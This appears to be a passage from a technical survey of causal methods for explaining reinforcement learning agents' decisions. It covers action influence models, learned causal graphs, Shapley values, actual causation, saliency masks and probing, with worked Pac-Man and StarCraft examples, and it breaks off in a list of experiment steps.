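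Suppose a Pac-Man agent turns left with probability 0.9 when the ghost is in the corridor and 0.3 when the corridor is empty, and otherwise turns right. In the observed run, the ghost was there and the agent turned left. A fresh run without the ghost has a 70% chance of a right turn. Replaying the observed run without the ghost using Gumbel-max gives $(0.9 - 0.3)/0.9$, or 67%. Across all compatible equations, the probability ranges from 67% to 78%. This range is narrow because a left turn was already likely, so observing it revealed little about the noise.

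Unlike a patient's luck, the agent's randomness comes from a program, so a developer who stores the random numbers can rerun the program on the altered state and get a definite answer without assuming an equation. But that answer may depend on a trivial detail, such as the order in which the program lists the actions. It is therefore better to show the ghost's effect on the policy by reporting that the probability of a left turn falls from 0.9 to 0.3, and to use the replay only to check whether the ghost made the difference in one particular game.

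## Causal graphs that link actions to rewards

A replay can show that a different action would have earned more, but it does not describe the steps between the action and the reward. In a strategy game, people often want to know those steps. Building a supply depot in StarCraft II earns nothing by itself, but it allows a larger army, which can later destroy the enemy's buildings. Several methods represent these steps as a causal graph and generate explanations from it.

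### The action influence model

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model. This is a structural causal model in which each arrow also carries the action that produces the effect. Their main example is an agent that plays a simplified version of StarCraft II with four actions and nine state variables. One path through its graph, with the actions in brackets, is:

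**workers → (build supply depot) supply depots → (train marine) army units → (attack) destroyed units and buildings**

Barracks have an arrow to army units too, because marines come from barracks.

Each variable has a separate equation for every action that affects it, instead of just one. The number of army units, for example, depends on depots and barracks only when the agent trains a marine:

$$\text{units} = F_{\text{units},\,\text{train}}(\text{depots}, \text{barracks})$$

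A person draws the arrows, and the computer learns the equations from the agent's recorded steps during training. Each step updates only the equations for the action the agent took. Madumal and colleagues argue that it is much easier to say which variable affects which than to model the whole environment, and that rough equations are good enough for explanations. They tried linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks.

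To answer "why did you build a supply depot?", the program starts at the variable that the action changes and follows the arrows until it reaches variables with no outgoing arrows, which stand for the rewards. A long chain would overwhelm the reader, so the program keeps only the variable that the action changes, the variable just before the reward, and the reward itself.

The depot chain is so short that the shortened explanation omits nothing. In a game like Crafter, a longer chain might run from wood to a table, a pickaxe, iron and a diamond. The shortened explanation would mention the wood, iron and diamond but leave out the table and pickaxe, so a newcomer would not learn how wood helps them get iron.

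### "Why not build barracks?"

To answer a "why not?" question, the program builds one chain for the actual action and one for the alternative, then reports where their values differ. In Madumal and colleagues' example, the agent has 12 workers, 1 supply depot, 2 barracks and 22 army units. It builds a supply depot, and somebody asks why it did not build barracks.

The program compares the actual state, which has 1 supply depot, with one in which building barracks would have been the best choice. The second state is identical except that it has 3 depots. The program's answer is that the agent wanted more depots because its goal is to destroy more units and buildings. The printed answer leaves out both depot counts, although they are the most informative part of the comparison.

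The example does not quite follow the paper's definition, under which only variables that come after the alternative action in the graph can change. Supply depots do not come after building barracks, yet their number changes, while the number of barracks stays at 2. The paper also mentions an "optimal/maximum" number of depots, which may be where the 3 comes from.

More importantly, the method doesn't test what the agent would do with 3 depots. The contrast suggests that the agent would then build barracks. That is a claim about the agent's policy, but the number 3 comes from a model of the game. An experimenter could check the claim by setting the number of depots to 3 and running the policy, as in methods that search for a counterfactual state.

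### How well the equations predict the agent

Madumal and colleagues tested whether the equations could predict the agent's next action. Their rule applies every equation to the current state and chooses the action whose equation predicts the largest change. If building would raise the number of depots from 1 to 2, and attacking would raise the number of destroyed units from 10 to 14, the rule predicts an attack. The rule is based on the idea that a good agent takes the action with the most impact, but the prediction can also depend on each variable's unit of measurement.

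In StarCraft II, the rule predicted the agent's action correctly 94.7% of the time with linear regression. In Bipedal Walker, where the agent controls a two-legged robot, it was right only about 57% of the time. Madumal and colleagues attribute this to the robot's continuous actions, which their model cannot handle accurately. Neural networks were rarely much better than linear regression. The results do not include the accuracy of always guessing the agent's most common action, so it is hard to tell how much of the 94.7% is due to the graph.

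### "It does A so that it can later do B"

The same researchers identified the model's main weakness in a follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020). The equations describe the environment, so they explain why an action would be good but not why the agent chose it. To describe the agent's choices, the researchers added a surrogate model, a decision tree that learns to imitate the agent's recorded actions.

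In their example, the tree predicts "build supply depot" when the agent has at most 5 army units and more than 2 barracks. The agent has 3 barracks, and somebody again asks why it did not build another. The program lowers the number of barracks just past the tree's threshold, to 1.99, and the tree then predicts "build barracks". The explanation contrasts 3 barracks with 1.99, although no game has 1.99 barracks and 2 would have been enough. But unlike the contrast between 1 depot and 3, this one comes from a model of the agent's behaviour.

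The researchers limited the tree to one leaf per action to keep explanations short. The table compares the tree's accuracy with the best result from the three kinds of equation.

| Task | Number of actions | Action influence model | Decision tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft II | 4 | 94.7% | 97.4% |
| Cart Pole | 2 | 86.0% | 96.8% |
| Taxi | 6 | 74.2% | 82.4% |
| Lunar Lander | 4 | 72.1% | 72.8% |
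| Mountain Car | 3 | 69.7% | 88.7% |
| Bipedal Walker | 4 | 56.9% | 68.0% |

The tree did better in every task. The Cart Pole tree has two leaves, so it splits only once, on one variable, yet it matched the agent almost 97% of the time. A high score in such a task is therefore weak evidence for a causal model. Larger trees helped little, and in StarCraft II accuracy fell to 86.0%.

The program still uses the hand-drawn graph to filter the tree's answer, keeping a variable only if it also lies on the causal chain of the action in question. This removes clutter but can also hide flaws in the agent. If a Pong agent follows the opponent's paddle, a tree fitted to its moves may reveal this. But a graph that correctly shows how to hit the ball would have no arrow from that paddle, so the filter would remove the most important part of the explanation.

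The follow-up paper also adds later actions to the explanation, because people who explained an agent's play had often mentioned what it would do next. Psychologists use the term "opportunity chain" for a sequence in which A enables B and B causes C. Building barracks, for example, enables the agent to train marines. A recurrent neural network predicts B, which the paper calls the distal action, from recent states and actions. The program mentions the predicted action only if it lies on the current action's causal chain. A typical answer is that the agent trains a marine to enable an attack, because it has fewer than the optimal 18 units.

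The word "enable" is justified if the graph is right, but the network only learns which actions tend to follow others. The accuracies in the table are for the tree, not these predictions. "So that it can attack" also suggests a plan. A policy that maps the current state to an action may train marines because doing so led to rewards during training, without any prediction of an attack.

### Learning the graph from recorded play

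Drawing the graph by hand is impractical in large tasks, and having a separate equation for every action is impossible if actions can take any value in a range. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) removes both limits.

Their method starts with a list of variables for the current state and action, and another for the next state and outcomes such as a crash. Arrows can run only from the first list to the second. To decide whether current variable $u_i$ affects next-step variable $v_j$, the method runs a conditional independence test:

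$$u_i \to v_j \quad \text{if and only if} \quad u_i \not\perp v_j \mid u_{-i}$$

Here $u_{-i}$ stands for all the other current variables. The test is whether $u_i$ still helps to predict $v_j$ once the others are known. At the Pac-Man junction, the ghost's position helps to predict a lost life even when we know the turn and the rest of the board, so it gets an arrow. If the colour of the walls varied at random, it would not help, so it would get no arrow.

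A neural network then learns to predict each next-step variable from its direct causes. It gives each state variable $i$ an influence weight that depends on the action:

$$\alpha_i^j = \frac{\exp(k_i \cdot q^j)}{1 + \sum_{i'} \exp(k_{i'} \cdot q^j)}$$

The vector $k_i$ belongs to the state variable, and the network computes $q^j$ from the action. The sum covers the state variables that are direct causes of $v_j$. For each action, the method drops the arrows whose weights are below a threshold. A single network therefore provides a different graph for each action, including continuous actions such as engine thrust.

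To explain an action, the program uses the model and the agent's policy to simulate the most likely course of the next few steps. It copies the graph once per step, joins the copies, and highlights every path to the rewards the user cares about. It can do the same for an action the agent did not take. As with van der Waa and colleagues' simulations, the most likely course can leave out a serious danger whose probability is below one half.

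Yu and colleagues checked the graphs in an environment where the causal links were known and misleading correlations had been planted. Their method classified 99.3% of the possible links correctly. Accuracy was 97.0% with separate tests for each action, which split the data into smaller sets, and 90.0% with influence weights but no independence tests. In a StarCraft II task, graphs based only on the weights contained absurd links, such as the number of supply depots increasing simply because time passes.

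In that task, the agent has 15 minutes to produce as many marines as possible. Yu and colleagues reduced hundreds of variables to six. The method correctly found that barracks require a supply depot, that marines come from barracks, and that depots limit the number of marines. A causal chain from depots to marines therefore explains why the agent builds depots.

The graph has no arrow from workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues think the agent had built extra workers too rarely to reveal this link. A missing arrow can therefore mean either no effect or too little evidence of one.

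This matters for their second example, a lander with continuous engine thrust. The graph shows that thrust changes the lander's speeds, which in turn change its angle and distance from the target, but it has no arrows into the variable for coming to rest. Yu and colleagues also attribute this to a lack of suitable data, but conclude that coming to rest is not an important consideration in the agent's policy. That does not follow, because an agent could steer towards a resting position in every game and still leave too little variation in the records for the test to detect a cause.

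The researchers also used the model to train agents on simulated steps. In four tasks, these agents learned about as well as agents trained with ordinary, densely connected models. Yu and colleagues argue that using the same model to train and explain an agent makes the explanations more faithful to the agent's intentions. Sharing the model does make the graph more likely to contain relationships that shaped the policy. But the policy is a separate network, and once trained, it picks actions without using the graph.

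### CausalXRL

The newest of these methods comes from *CausalXRL* (Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller, 2026). Zhang et al. object that attaching arrows to actions explains little in games where a player commands many units at once. For instance, an arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base shows only what such units can do. Their arrows instead connect quantities that experts consider meaningful. In MicroRTS, these are the numbers of each type of unit and building on each side, such as the number of barracks the agent (blue) has, or the number of Heavies, a strong type of fighter, its opponent (red) has.

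The method replays recorded games and notes how each quantity changes from one stored state to the next. For each pair of quantities, it estimates how much one affects the change in the other. It uses Bayesian additive regression trees, a model that adds up the predictions of many small trees and also gives a measure of its own uncertainty. If $f_i$ predicts the change in quantity $i$, the estimated effect of quantity $j$ is

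$$\tau_{ji} = f_i(x_j = 1, \text{others}) - f_i(x_j = 0, \text{others})$$

The quantities are standardised, so 0 is the average and 1 is one standard deviation above it. The method computes this difference many times, with the other quantities at their recorded values, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the results have the same sign. This produces a global graph for all the recorded games. The same trees also provide a local graph for a single state, with a strength for each arrow.

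With $n$ quantities, there are about $n^2$ pairs to examine. Zhang and colleagues compare this with independence-testing algorithms whose worst-case complexity grows as $n^{k+2}$, where $k$ is the largest number of neighbours any quantity has in the true graph. With 14 quantities and $k = 3$, these figures are 196 and about 538,000. Yu and colleagues' method tests each pair once, so it also needs only about $n^2$ tests. The speed comparison in the table is with two standard algorithms, PC and FCI.

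To test whether the graphs match the agents' behaviour, Zhang and colleagues included the action as a variable in the graph and predicted it from its direct causes. They compared these predictions with those of a linear model and a decision tree that could use the whole state.

| Task | Quantities | Linear model | Decision tree | CausalXRL | Time for PC / FCI / CausalXRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
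| Cart Pole | 4 | 88.5% | 94.1% | 91.4% | 1.7 / 0.8 / 0.1 s |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 81.3% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 12.6 / 5.1 / 0.3 s |
| PongDuel | 12 | 81.5% | 88.3% | 90.2% | 23.2 / 8.7 / 0.5 s |
| MicroRTS-Lite | 14 | 75.3% | 80.3% | 86.0% | 20.9 / 7.4 / 0.5 s |

CausalXRL is less accurate than the decision tree in Cart Pole but more accurate in the other three tasks, with the largest lead in MicroRTS-Lite. Its higher accuracy may come mostly from the type of model rather than the causal graph, because CausalXRL predicts actions with sums of many trees, which usually outperform a single tree. A fairer test would give the same kind of model the whole state without a graph. Zhang and colleagues tested only on recorded steps where the action had at least one cause in the graph, so the accuracies do not cover states that the graph cannot explain.

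The timings show that CausalXRL is fast, but there was no test of its arrows against known links like the one in Yu and colleagues' work. When Zhang and colleagues raised the required certainty from 90% to 95%, five arrows disappeared from their MicroRTS graph. Three of these follow from the rules of the game: bases produce workers, workers build barracks, and barracks produce Heavies. The 95% setting they chose therefore misses true causes, probably because these operate only in some situations.

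At 99%, the arrows between blue Heavies and blue Ranged units, which shoot from a distance, disappeared too. In the main example's local graph, negative arrows run both ways between these two types, which Zhang and colleagues interpret as a trade-off in what the agent builds. The same graph suggests that either type would reduce the number of red Heavies. A blue Ranged unit later destroyed a red Heavy in the recorded game, and a blue Heavy destroyed one in a simulation with more blue Heavies. These outcomes are consistent with the arrows, but two fights are too few to confirm an average effect.

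### Hidden common causes

An arrow estimated from recorded play can be wrong if something outside the graph affects both variables it connects. In *CausalXRL*, Zhang and colleagues assume conditional ignorability, which means that no such factor remains once the other recorded quantities are held fixed. They justify this by saying that all relevant state variables are in the data.

The formulas for this problem appear in a survey by da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*. If $u$ is a hidden cause of both the action and the reward, the average reward after an observed action and after a forced action are

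$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, u]\, P(u \mid s, a)$$

$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s, do(a)] = \sum_u \mathbb{E}[R \mid s, a, u]\, P(u \mid s)$$

The last term differs because observing the action gives information about $u$, whereas forcing it does not. This is why the log of right turns at the Pac-Man junction, which left out the ghosts, was misleading.

The same thing can happen in a strategy game. Suppose the enemy is attacking the agent's base half the time. The agent has Ranged units in 80% of attacks but only 20% of quiet periods. In an attack, it loses 3 workers if it has Ranged units and 5 if it doesn't. It loses none in quiet periods.

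| | With Ranged units | Without Ranged units |
|---|---|---|
| Share of recorded cases with an attack | 80% | 20% |
| Average workers lost in the records | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| Average workers lost if the experimenter decides | 1.5 | 2.5 |

In the records, Ranged units appear to reduce the agent's worker count by 1.4 on average, although they actually save one worker. Including the attack in the graph would correct this estimate, but a graph of unit counts leaves it out because an attack depends on where the units are. The MicroRTS agent receives the position and health of every unit, so it can act on information that the graph omits, even though nothing in the game is hidden from it. Yu and colleagues' six-variable version of StarCraft II has the same weakness. The assumption is more plausible in Cart Pole, where the four numbers in the graph are everything the agent receives.

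Zhang and colleagues include the elapsed time because many quantities rise together as a game goes on. But when their printed algorithm estimates what affects the change in red Heavies, it does not hold fixed the current number of red Heavies, which is another likely common cause. When there are more red Heavies, more can die, and the agent may build Ranged units in response to them. Ranged units could then appear to reduce the number of red Heavies even if they had no effect.

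### Perturbing the agent's actions

An experimenter can avoid this problem by changing the actions at random. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, add a small random amount to each action before the agent carries it out. Because these amounts are random, no hidden factor can influence both them and the return. If the return tends to be higher when the shift at a certain moment is positive, the shift must be causing the increase.

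An episode has hundreds of states and actions, and Kekić and colleagues want to summarise them in a very small causal model with one cause $Z$ and one effect $Y$:

$$Y = \alpha Z + \text{noise}$$

$Y$ is the return. The method learns a function $\tau$ that computes $Z$ from the states and actions of an episode, and a function $\omega$ that computes how far a given set of shifts should move $Z$.

The functions $\tau$ and $\omega$ have to satisfy a consistency condition. Shifting the actions in the real task and summarising the resulting episodes with $\tau$ should give the same distribution of $Z$ and $Y$ as moving $Z$ by the amount $\omega$ gives and predicting the results with the small model. For example, suppose an agent makes two pushes, $A_1$ and $A_2$, the second push does not depend on the first, and the return is $2A_1 + A_2$ plus noise. Then $Z = 2A_1 + A_2$ satisfies the condition,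 with $\omega = 2\delta_1 + \delta_2$ for shifts $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. Raising the first push by 1 and lowering the second by 1 raises both $Z$ and the average return by 1. If the summary ignored the second push, the small model would predict a rise of 2.

In real tasks the match is only approximate, so the method minimises the average mismatch over many sets of shifts. It also pushes the distribution of $Z$ towards a bell curve, because a very flexible function could otherwise match the averages and spreads while giving $Z$ a strange distribution.

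An explanation would be of little use if many different summaries satisfied the condition. Kekić and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an exact summary is unique apart from its scale and starting point. If there were two, their averages would have to agree under every possible shift, so the average of their difference would always be zero. For most common kinds of noise, including Gaussian noise, this is possible only if the difference is zero everywhere. In tests on ten artificial systems with known solutions, the method found the right summary.

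The proof does not cover the experiments with agents, because it requires shifts of every size to every state and action. In the experiments, the researchers shifted only the actions, and by limited amounts. They conjecture that if the shifts leave out part of the range, infinitely many summaries can minimise the mismatch. The proof also assumes that the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, which rules out a hidden common cause.

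### A lopsided pendulum and a table-tennis robot

Kekić and colleagues first tried the method on agents that swing a pendulum upright and balance it. The motor is too weak to lift the pendulum directly, so the agent has to swing it back and forth. They ran 100 episodes for each of 100,000 sets of shifts. To make the summary readable, they built $\tau$ as a sum of contributions from each variable at each moment, which they could display as heat maps.

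The maps for one agent showed that it did better when the pendulum started at the lower right and swung clockwise than when it started at the lower left and swung anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so a perfect agent would do equally well on both sides. The average rewards for the two groups of starting positions confirmed the difference.

For a second agent, the map of $\omega$ showed that more negative torque would raise the return, especially later on. In the recordings, the agent often failed to hold the pendulum upright, let it tip over in the positive direction and then had to swing it through a full turn. More negative torque at the top would have prevented this.

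In the second task, a simulated robot arm had to return table-tennis balls. It did better when it swung back before the ball arrived and then forward to meet it, and worse when it swung forward too early. It also had more trouble with balls that travelled towards the outer edge of the table or bounced close to the net. An analysis of 400 missed balls supported this, since more passed above the racket than below it, and more on the outer side than the inner side.

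The random shifts support the advice about torque more strongly than the finding about the arm's position, because the torque itself was shifted. The arm's position changed only as a result, along with its speed and everything else that followed, so the position map may partly reflect other variables. To confirm that an early forward swing is the problem, one could shift the timing of the swing and leave the rest of the movement unchanged.

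The shifts must also be small enough for the agent to keep playing as usual. Kekić and colleagues chose the largest size that did not seriously reduce performance. Their approach suits continuous actions such as torque. For discrete actions, such as the moves in Pac-Man, they suggest shifting the numbers from which the policy samples its actions.

### Which part of a graph describes the agent

A hand-drawn graph of Pac-Man describes the game rather than the agent. Like a COViz video, it would give the same explanation for a left turn at the junction whether the agent avoids the ghost or always turns left. Such a graph can still be useful. In a 120-person study, explanations from Madumal and colleagues' model helped people predict a StarCraft II agent's next action. People can often guess what a competent agent will do once they know what earns reward, but this fails for a flawed agent.

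A surrogate fitted to recorded actions could distinguish the two agents, because only the ghost-avoiding agent's turn depends on the ghost. But this works only if the recordings include the junction both with and without a ghost. If a ghost was always there, the two agents' records would be identical.

Even an accurate surrogate describes only what the agent does. Zhang and colleagues call their graphs "causal surrogates of the trained policy's behavior" and do not present them as the agent's internal reasoning. An accuracy of 86.0% also means the surrogate predicts the wrong action about one time in seven, and an explanation based on that prediction would give reasons for a move the agent did not make. A program can catch such cases by comparing the surrogate's prediction with the agent's actual move, and could then withhold the explanation.

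The MicroRTS graphs are harder to interpret because they mix several sources of influence. The arrow from red barracks to red Heavies reflects the game's rules and the opponent's choices, while an arrow from blue barracks to blue Ranged units reflects the rules and the agent's choices. Eight experts found the graphs useful for following the agent's strategy, but the graphs don't show which arrows reflect the agent's choices. An experimenter could find out by recording a second agent against the same opponent and comparing the two graphs. An arrow that appears for only one agent suggests that their policies differ, while an arrow that appears for both may be part of the game. This comparison would not identify the signals inside the network that produced a choice, which requires intervening on the network.

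## Which inputs and internal signals caused the action

Deleting the ghost at the Pac-Man junction shows whether the agent's left turn depended on it. This test can fail if the action has more than one cause. Suppose two ghosts are in the corridor on the right, and either would be enough to make the agent turn left. If the experimenter deletes only one ghost, the agent still turns left because of the other. The test therefore identifies neither ghost as a cause, although the agent would turn right if both were gone.

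### Actual causes and responsibility

Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl defined an "actual cause" in a way that handles such cases. The experimenter may first change some other variables, called the witness set, and then test the suspected cause. Nashed, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision Making*, apply the definition to agents. In plain terms, a set of facts $X$ is a cause of an action if:

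1. $X$ was true and the agent took the action.
2. For some setting of the witness set, changing $X$ as well would have changed the action.
3. With $X$ left as it was, the agent would still have taken the action under that setting, and also if only part of the witness set had changed.

$X$ is an actual cause if no smaller part of it meets all three conditions.

The near ghost meets these conditions if the witness set is the far ghost. With the far ghost removed, the agent turns right if the near ghost is also deleted and still turns left if it isn't. The third condition rules out $X$ as the cause of a change that the witness set produced by itself.

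Hana Chockler and Halpern added a score for how responsible each cause is:

$$\rho = \frac{1}{1+k}$$

Here $k$ is the smallest number of other variables the experimenter has to change before $X$ makes a difference. A lone ghost scores 1, and each of our two ghosts scores 1/2.

The two ghosts together also meet the conditions with nothing else changed, so the pair scores 1. But the pair is not an actual cause, because each ghost is already one on its own. This rule keeps explanations short, but here it excludes what is probably the best answer, that there were ghosts in the corridor.

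### Shapley values

The economist Lloyd Shapley worked out a way to divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features of the state, and $v(C)$ is the output when only the features in the set $C$ are available. With $F$ for the set of all features, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|F|-|C|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

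This is the average amount that feature $i$ adds across all orders in which the features could join the team. For the two ghosts, let $v$ be 1 if the agent turns left and 0 if it turns right. If the near ghost joins first, it changes the turn from right to left and adds 1. If it joins second, the agent is already turning left, so the near ghost adds 0. Its Shapley value is therefore 1/2, the same as its responsibility.

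| Ghosts in the corridor | Turn if one ghost is deleted | Responsibility of each | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Right | 1 | 1 |
| Two, and either is enough | Left | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two, and the agent turns left only for both | Right | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three, and any one is enough | Left | 1/3 | 1/3 |

The scores differ in the third row, where deleting either ghost changes the turn. Each ghost is therefore fully responsible, but its Shapley value is 1/2 because the two values have to add up to the total effect, which is 1. So we can't tell from a Shapley value of 1/2 whether the agent would have acted differently without that ghost.

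Shapley values also depend on what replaces a missing feature. The table treats a missing ghost as absent from the corridor. Another common choice is to average over the values the feature could have had. If each ghost is in the corridor half the time, independently of the other, the agent turns left 75% of the time when neither position is known. Only the remaining 25% is divided between the ghosts, so the value for each ghost in the second row falls from 1/2 to 1/8.

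One also has to choose which of an agent's outputs to explain. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, argue that earlier uses of Shapley values in reinforcement learning were incorrect or incomplete, and that researchers had overlooked the agent's performance as something to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) treats an agent's behaviour, outcomes and predictions separately. The same input can have a different Shapley value for each. For the agent that always turns left, a ghost has a Shapley value of 0 for behaviour but may have a large one for the agent's predicted return.

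### MeanRESP

Nashed and colleagues turned the Halpern–Pearl definition into an algorithm called MeanRESP. It takes a set of features, tries other settings of the remaining features, and runs the policy each time to check the conditions. The score is an average over these settings, so it is usually lower than $1/(1+k)$. If each of our two ghosts can only be present or absent, the algorithm as printed gives each a score of 1/8. For the near ghost's score, the far ghost has to be absent, which is one of its two settings, and the near ghost changes the turn in one of its two settings, which gives 1/4. The algorithm then halves this because one other variable had to change. The scores can rank causes, but $k$ can't be inferred from them.

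Checking every setting soon becomes impossible as the number of features grows, so Nashed and colleagues also sample settings at random. Sampling can miss causes, mainly those with low scores, but anything it labels a cause is one, because a single setting that meets the conditions is proof.

A simplified case study illustrates the scores with a robot on a 9 by 6 grid with four goals. The robot's inputs are its location, its time to failure and the type of location (ordinary, hazardous or suitable for repairs). In one scenario, it moved left when its time to failure was down to 2. The time to failure scored 0.85, the location 0.68 and the type of location 0.60. This makes sense because the robot would have broken down on the direct route to one of the goals.

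To test the type of location separately, the algorithm has to create a state with a repair point where the map has none. A planner can compute an action for such a state, but a trained network might respond erratically to it.

MeanRESP can also change the rewards instead of the state. In another scenario, the robot moved left because of the rewards at goal 3, which scored 0.55, and goal 1, which scored 0.30. When each repair earned the robot 2 points instead of costing it 1, goal 1 was no longer a cause. The robot now planned to stay at a repair point indefinitely to collect points, so it would never reach goal 1. A developer could see from this explanation that the reward for repairs was a mistake.

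These reward explanations describe the robot's internal computation. The robot plans its actions using stored rewards and probabilities, so the experimenter can change one of these numbers and run the planner again. A trained policy network doesn't store its rewards in this way, and Nashed and colleagues accept that questions about how rewards caused an action can't usefully be asked of it.

They also compared MeanRESP with a method based on Shapley values, using 60 random states from Lunar Lander, Taxi, Blackjack and a motorway simulator. The methods' lists of top features differed by about 10–20% on average. Two versions of the Halpern–Pearl definition sometimes agreed less with each other than with the Shapley values. These agents had no planted differences, so the comparison can't show which list was right.

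Nashed and colleagues state that a single feature's Shapley value is never lower than its responsibility score, but their proof overlooks features that have opposite effects in different situations. Suppose a Pac-Man agent normally turns left to avoid a ghost, but turns right to chase it after eating a power pill. When there is no ghost, the agent turns right normally and left after a power pill. In the случае to be explained, the agent sees a ghost, has not eaten a power pill and turns left. If all four combinations of ghost and power pill are equally likely, the ghost's Shapley value is 0.25, because the cases with a power pill cancel out part of its effect. The paper's formula for responsibility counts those cases as zero, so the ghost's responsibility score is higher, at 0.31.

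### Counterfactual Shapley Values

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning*, use Shapley values to explain why an agent prefers its best action $a^*$ to another action $a$. The quantity they divide among the features is the difference between the two action-values:

$$v(C) = Q^C(s^C, a^*) - Q^C(s^C, a)$$

$s^C$ contains only the features in $C$, and $Q^C$ comes from a separate agent trained on those features alone. Four features require training 15 agents, and 20 would require more than a million.

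Shi and colleagues first test their method on a gridworld in which the best move from every cell is to the right. In the top left cell, moving right is worth 11 and moving up is worth 9. The method attributes all of the 2-point difference to the column and none to the row, so they conclude that the column matters more to the decision. Subtracting the ordinary Shapley values gives the same attribution, since the row's value is 3.2 for both moves, while the column's is 7.8 for moving right and 5.8 for moving up.

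However, an agent can play this gridworld perfectly by always moving right, whatever its position. Neither coordinate is an actual cause of that agent's moves. The Shapley values measure how much each coordinate helps to predict the advantage of moving right, which is a fact about the task. They also come from agents other than the one being explained, so they are weak evidence about which coordinates that agent uses.

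Shi and colleagues also tested Frozen Lake and Taxi. In one Frozen Lake state, they attribute 0.12 of the advantage of moving south over moving north to the first coordinate and 0.93 to the second. They write this state as both (0, 2) and [2, 0], so it is unclear which coordinate is the row.

In Taxi, the agent drives on a 5 by 5 grid to pick up a passenger and drop them off. When the passenger has arrived, the best action is to let them out. By definition, the four contributions should add up to the advantage of this action over an alternative, so their total shouldn't be negative. For one alternative, the printed contributions are −3.9, −1.9, −0.3 and 0.2, which total −5.9. Either the learned values or the table must be wrong, so the Taxi results are not a sound basis for an explanation.

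### Contrastive masks

A game screen has too many pixels to test every combination. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Why the Agent Made that Decision*, instead train a network, VisionMask, to mark the pixels that matter. It draws a saliency map $m_i$ for each action $i$ that the agent could take. The map then decides which pixels of the screen $s$ to keep, and the game's background $r$ replaces the others:

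$$s_i = s \odot m_i + r \odot (1 - m_i)$$

During training, the agent receives these masked screens, and VisionMask adjusts its maps to meet four requirements. The map for the chosen action should make the agent choose that action. The maps for other actions should lead it away from the chosen action. When the agent receives only the pixels that a map leaves out, it should rate all actions equally. Finally, each map should cover a small part of the screen.

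If there were two ghosts in the corridor, a map that kept only one would meet the first requirement. The third requirement should make the map include the other ghost too, because the agent would still turn left if the leftover pixels it received contained a ghost. The map for "right" might mark the pill, which would help answer "why not right?" by showing what favoured that move.

Zuo and colleagues measured how often the agent chose the same action when it saw the masked screen instead of the original. The table compares VisionMask with Explainer, a similar network made for image classifiers, and with the blurring method from *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*.

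| Environment | VisionMask | Explainer | Blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Mario Bros. | 95.9% | 92.2% | 16.9% |
| Enduro | 98.7% | 90.2% | 27.4% |
| Seaquest | 99.6% | 95.3% | 44.6% |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 98.7% | 97.6% | 46.1% |
| VizDoom | 87.8% | 84.2% | 75.2% |
| Highway | 98.1% | 95.0% | 92.7% |

VisionMask has an advantage here because its training rewards this result, while the blurring method was not designed to produce screens an agent could play from. Two other tests add or remove pixels in order of importance and track the probability of the agent's action. When pixels were added, VisionMask gave the highest average probability in all six environments. Its lead was large in Super Mario Bros. (67.6% against 49.0% for Explainer) but under one percentage point in VizDoom and Highway. When pixels were removed, it gave the lowest probability in five of the six, by small margins.

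These scores also depend on what replaces the missing pixels. In Super Mario Bros., filling them with black instead of the game's background lowered the score for adding pixels from 67.5% to 51.7%. Like SAFE-RL, VisionMask trains directly against the agent, so a map could succeed by leaving a pattern of pixels that triggers the action for an unrelated reason.

Zuo and colleagues therefore also removed whole objects that the maps had marked. In one screen, Mario moved left and the map marked a piranha plant. When they removed the plant, the agent jumped to the right. In Seaquest, removing a shark made the agent stop firing. This is the same experiment as deleting the ghost, except that the map is used to choose which object to remove. It is a better use of a saliency map than treating the bright regions as an explanation, which Atrey and colleagues showed to be unreliable.

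### Responsibility among several agents

If several agents act together, the same definitions can divide responsibility for an outcome among them. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) starts with a well-known example in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later. The full Halpern–Pearl definition still counts Suzy's throw as the cause because it lets us hold intermediate events at their actual values. Billy's rock never hit the bottle, and if we keep that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw. A long task with many agents has too many combinations of actions to check, so the paper uses a tree search to find actual causes and then computes each agent's responsibility from them. An agent may also be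 able to manipulate its own share of the responsibility, and *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* adapts the definitions to account for this.

### Finding and changing a signal inside a network

The situation with Suzy and Billy can also arise inside a neural network. Suppose one signal in a Pac-Man network indicates the near ghost, another indicates the far ghost, and either one is enough to make the network choose "left". In one network, both signals are active when both ghosts are present. In another, the near-ghost signal switches off the far-ghost signal, so only the near ghost affects the turn. We can't distinguish these networks by deleting ghosts from the screen, because each turns left unless both ghosts are gone.

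To distinguish the two networks, the experimenter has to block the near-ghost signal just before it reaches the output and leave everything else unchanged. The first network still turns left because its far-ghost signal is active, but the second turns right.

An experiment of this kind has four steps:

1. Run the agent in many states and record its activations, which are the numbers that the units in the network produce. Note for each state whether the concept of interest applies, such as a ghost in the corridor.
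2. Look for activations that follow the concept. The experimenter can inspect single units or train a probe, a simple model that predicts the concept from the activations. A linear probe computes $w \cdot h + b$, where $h$ is the list of activations and training sets $w$ and $b$.
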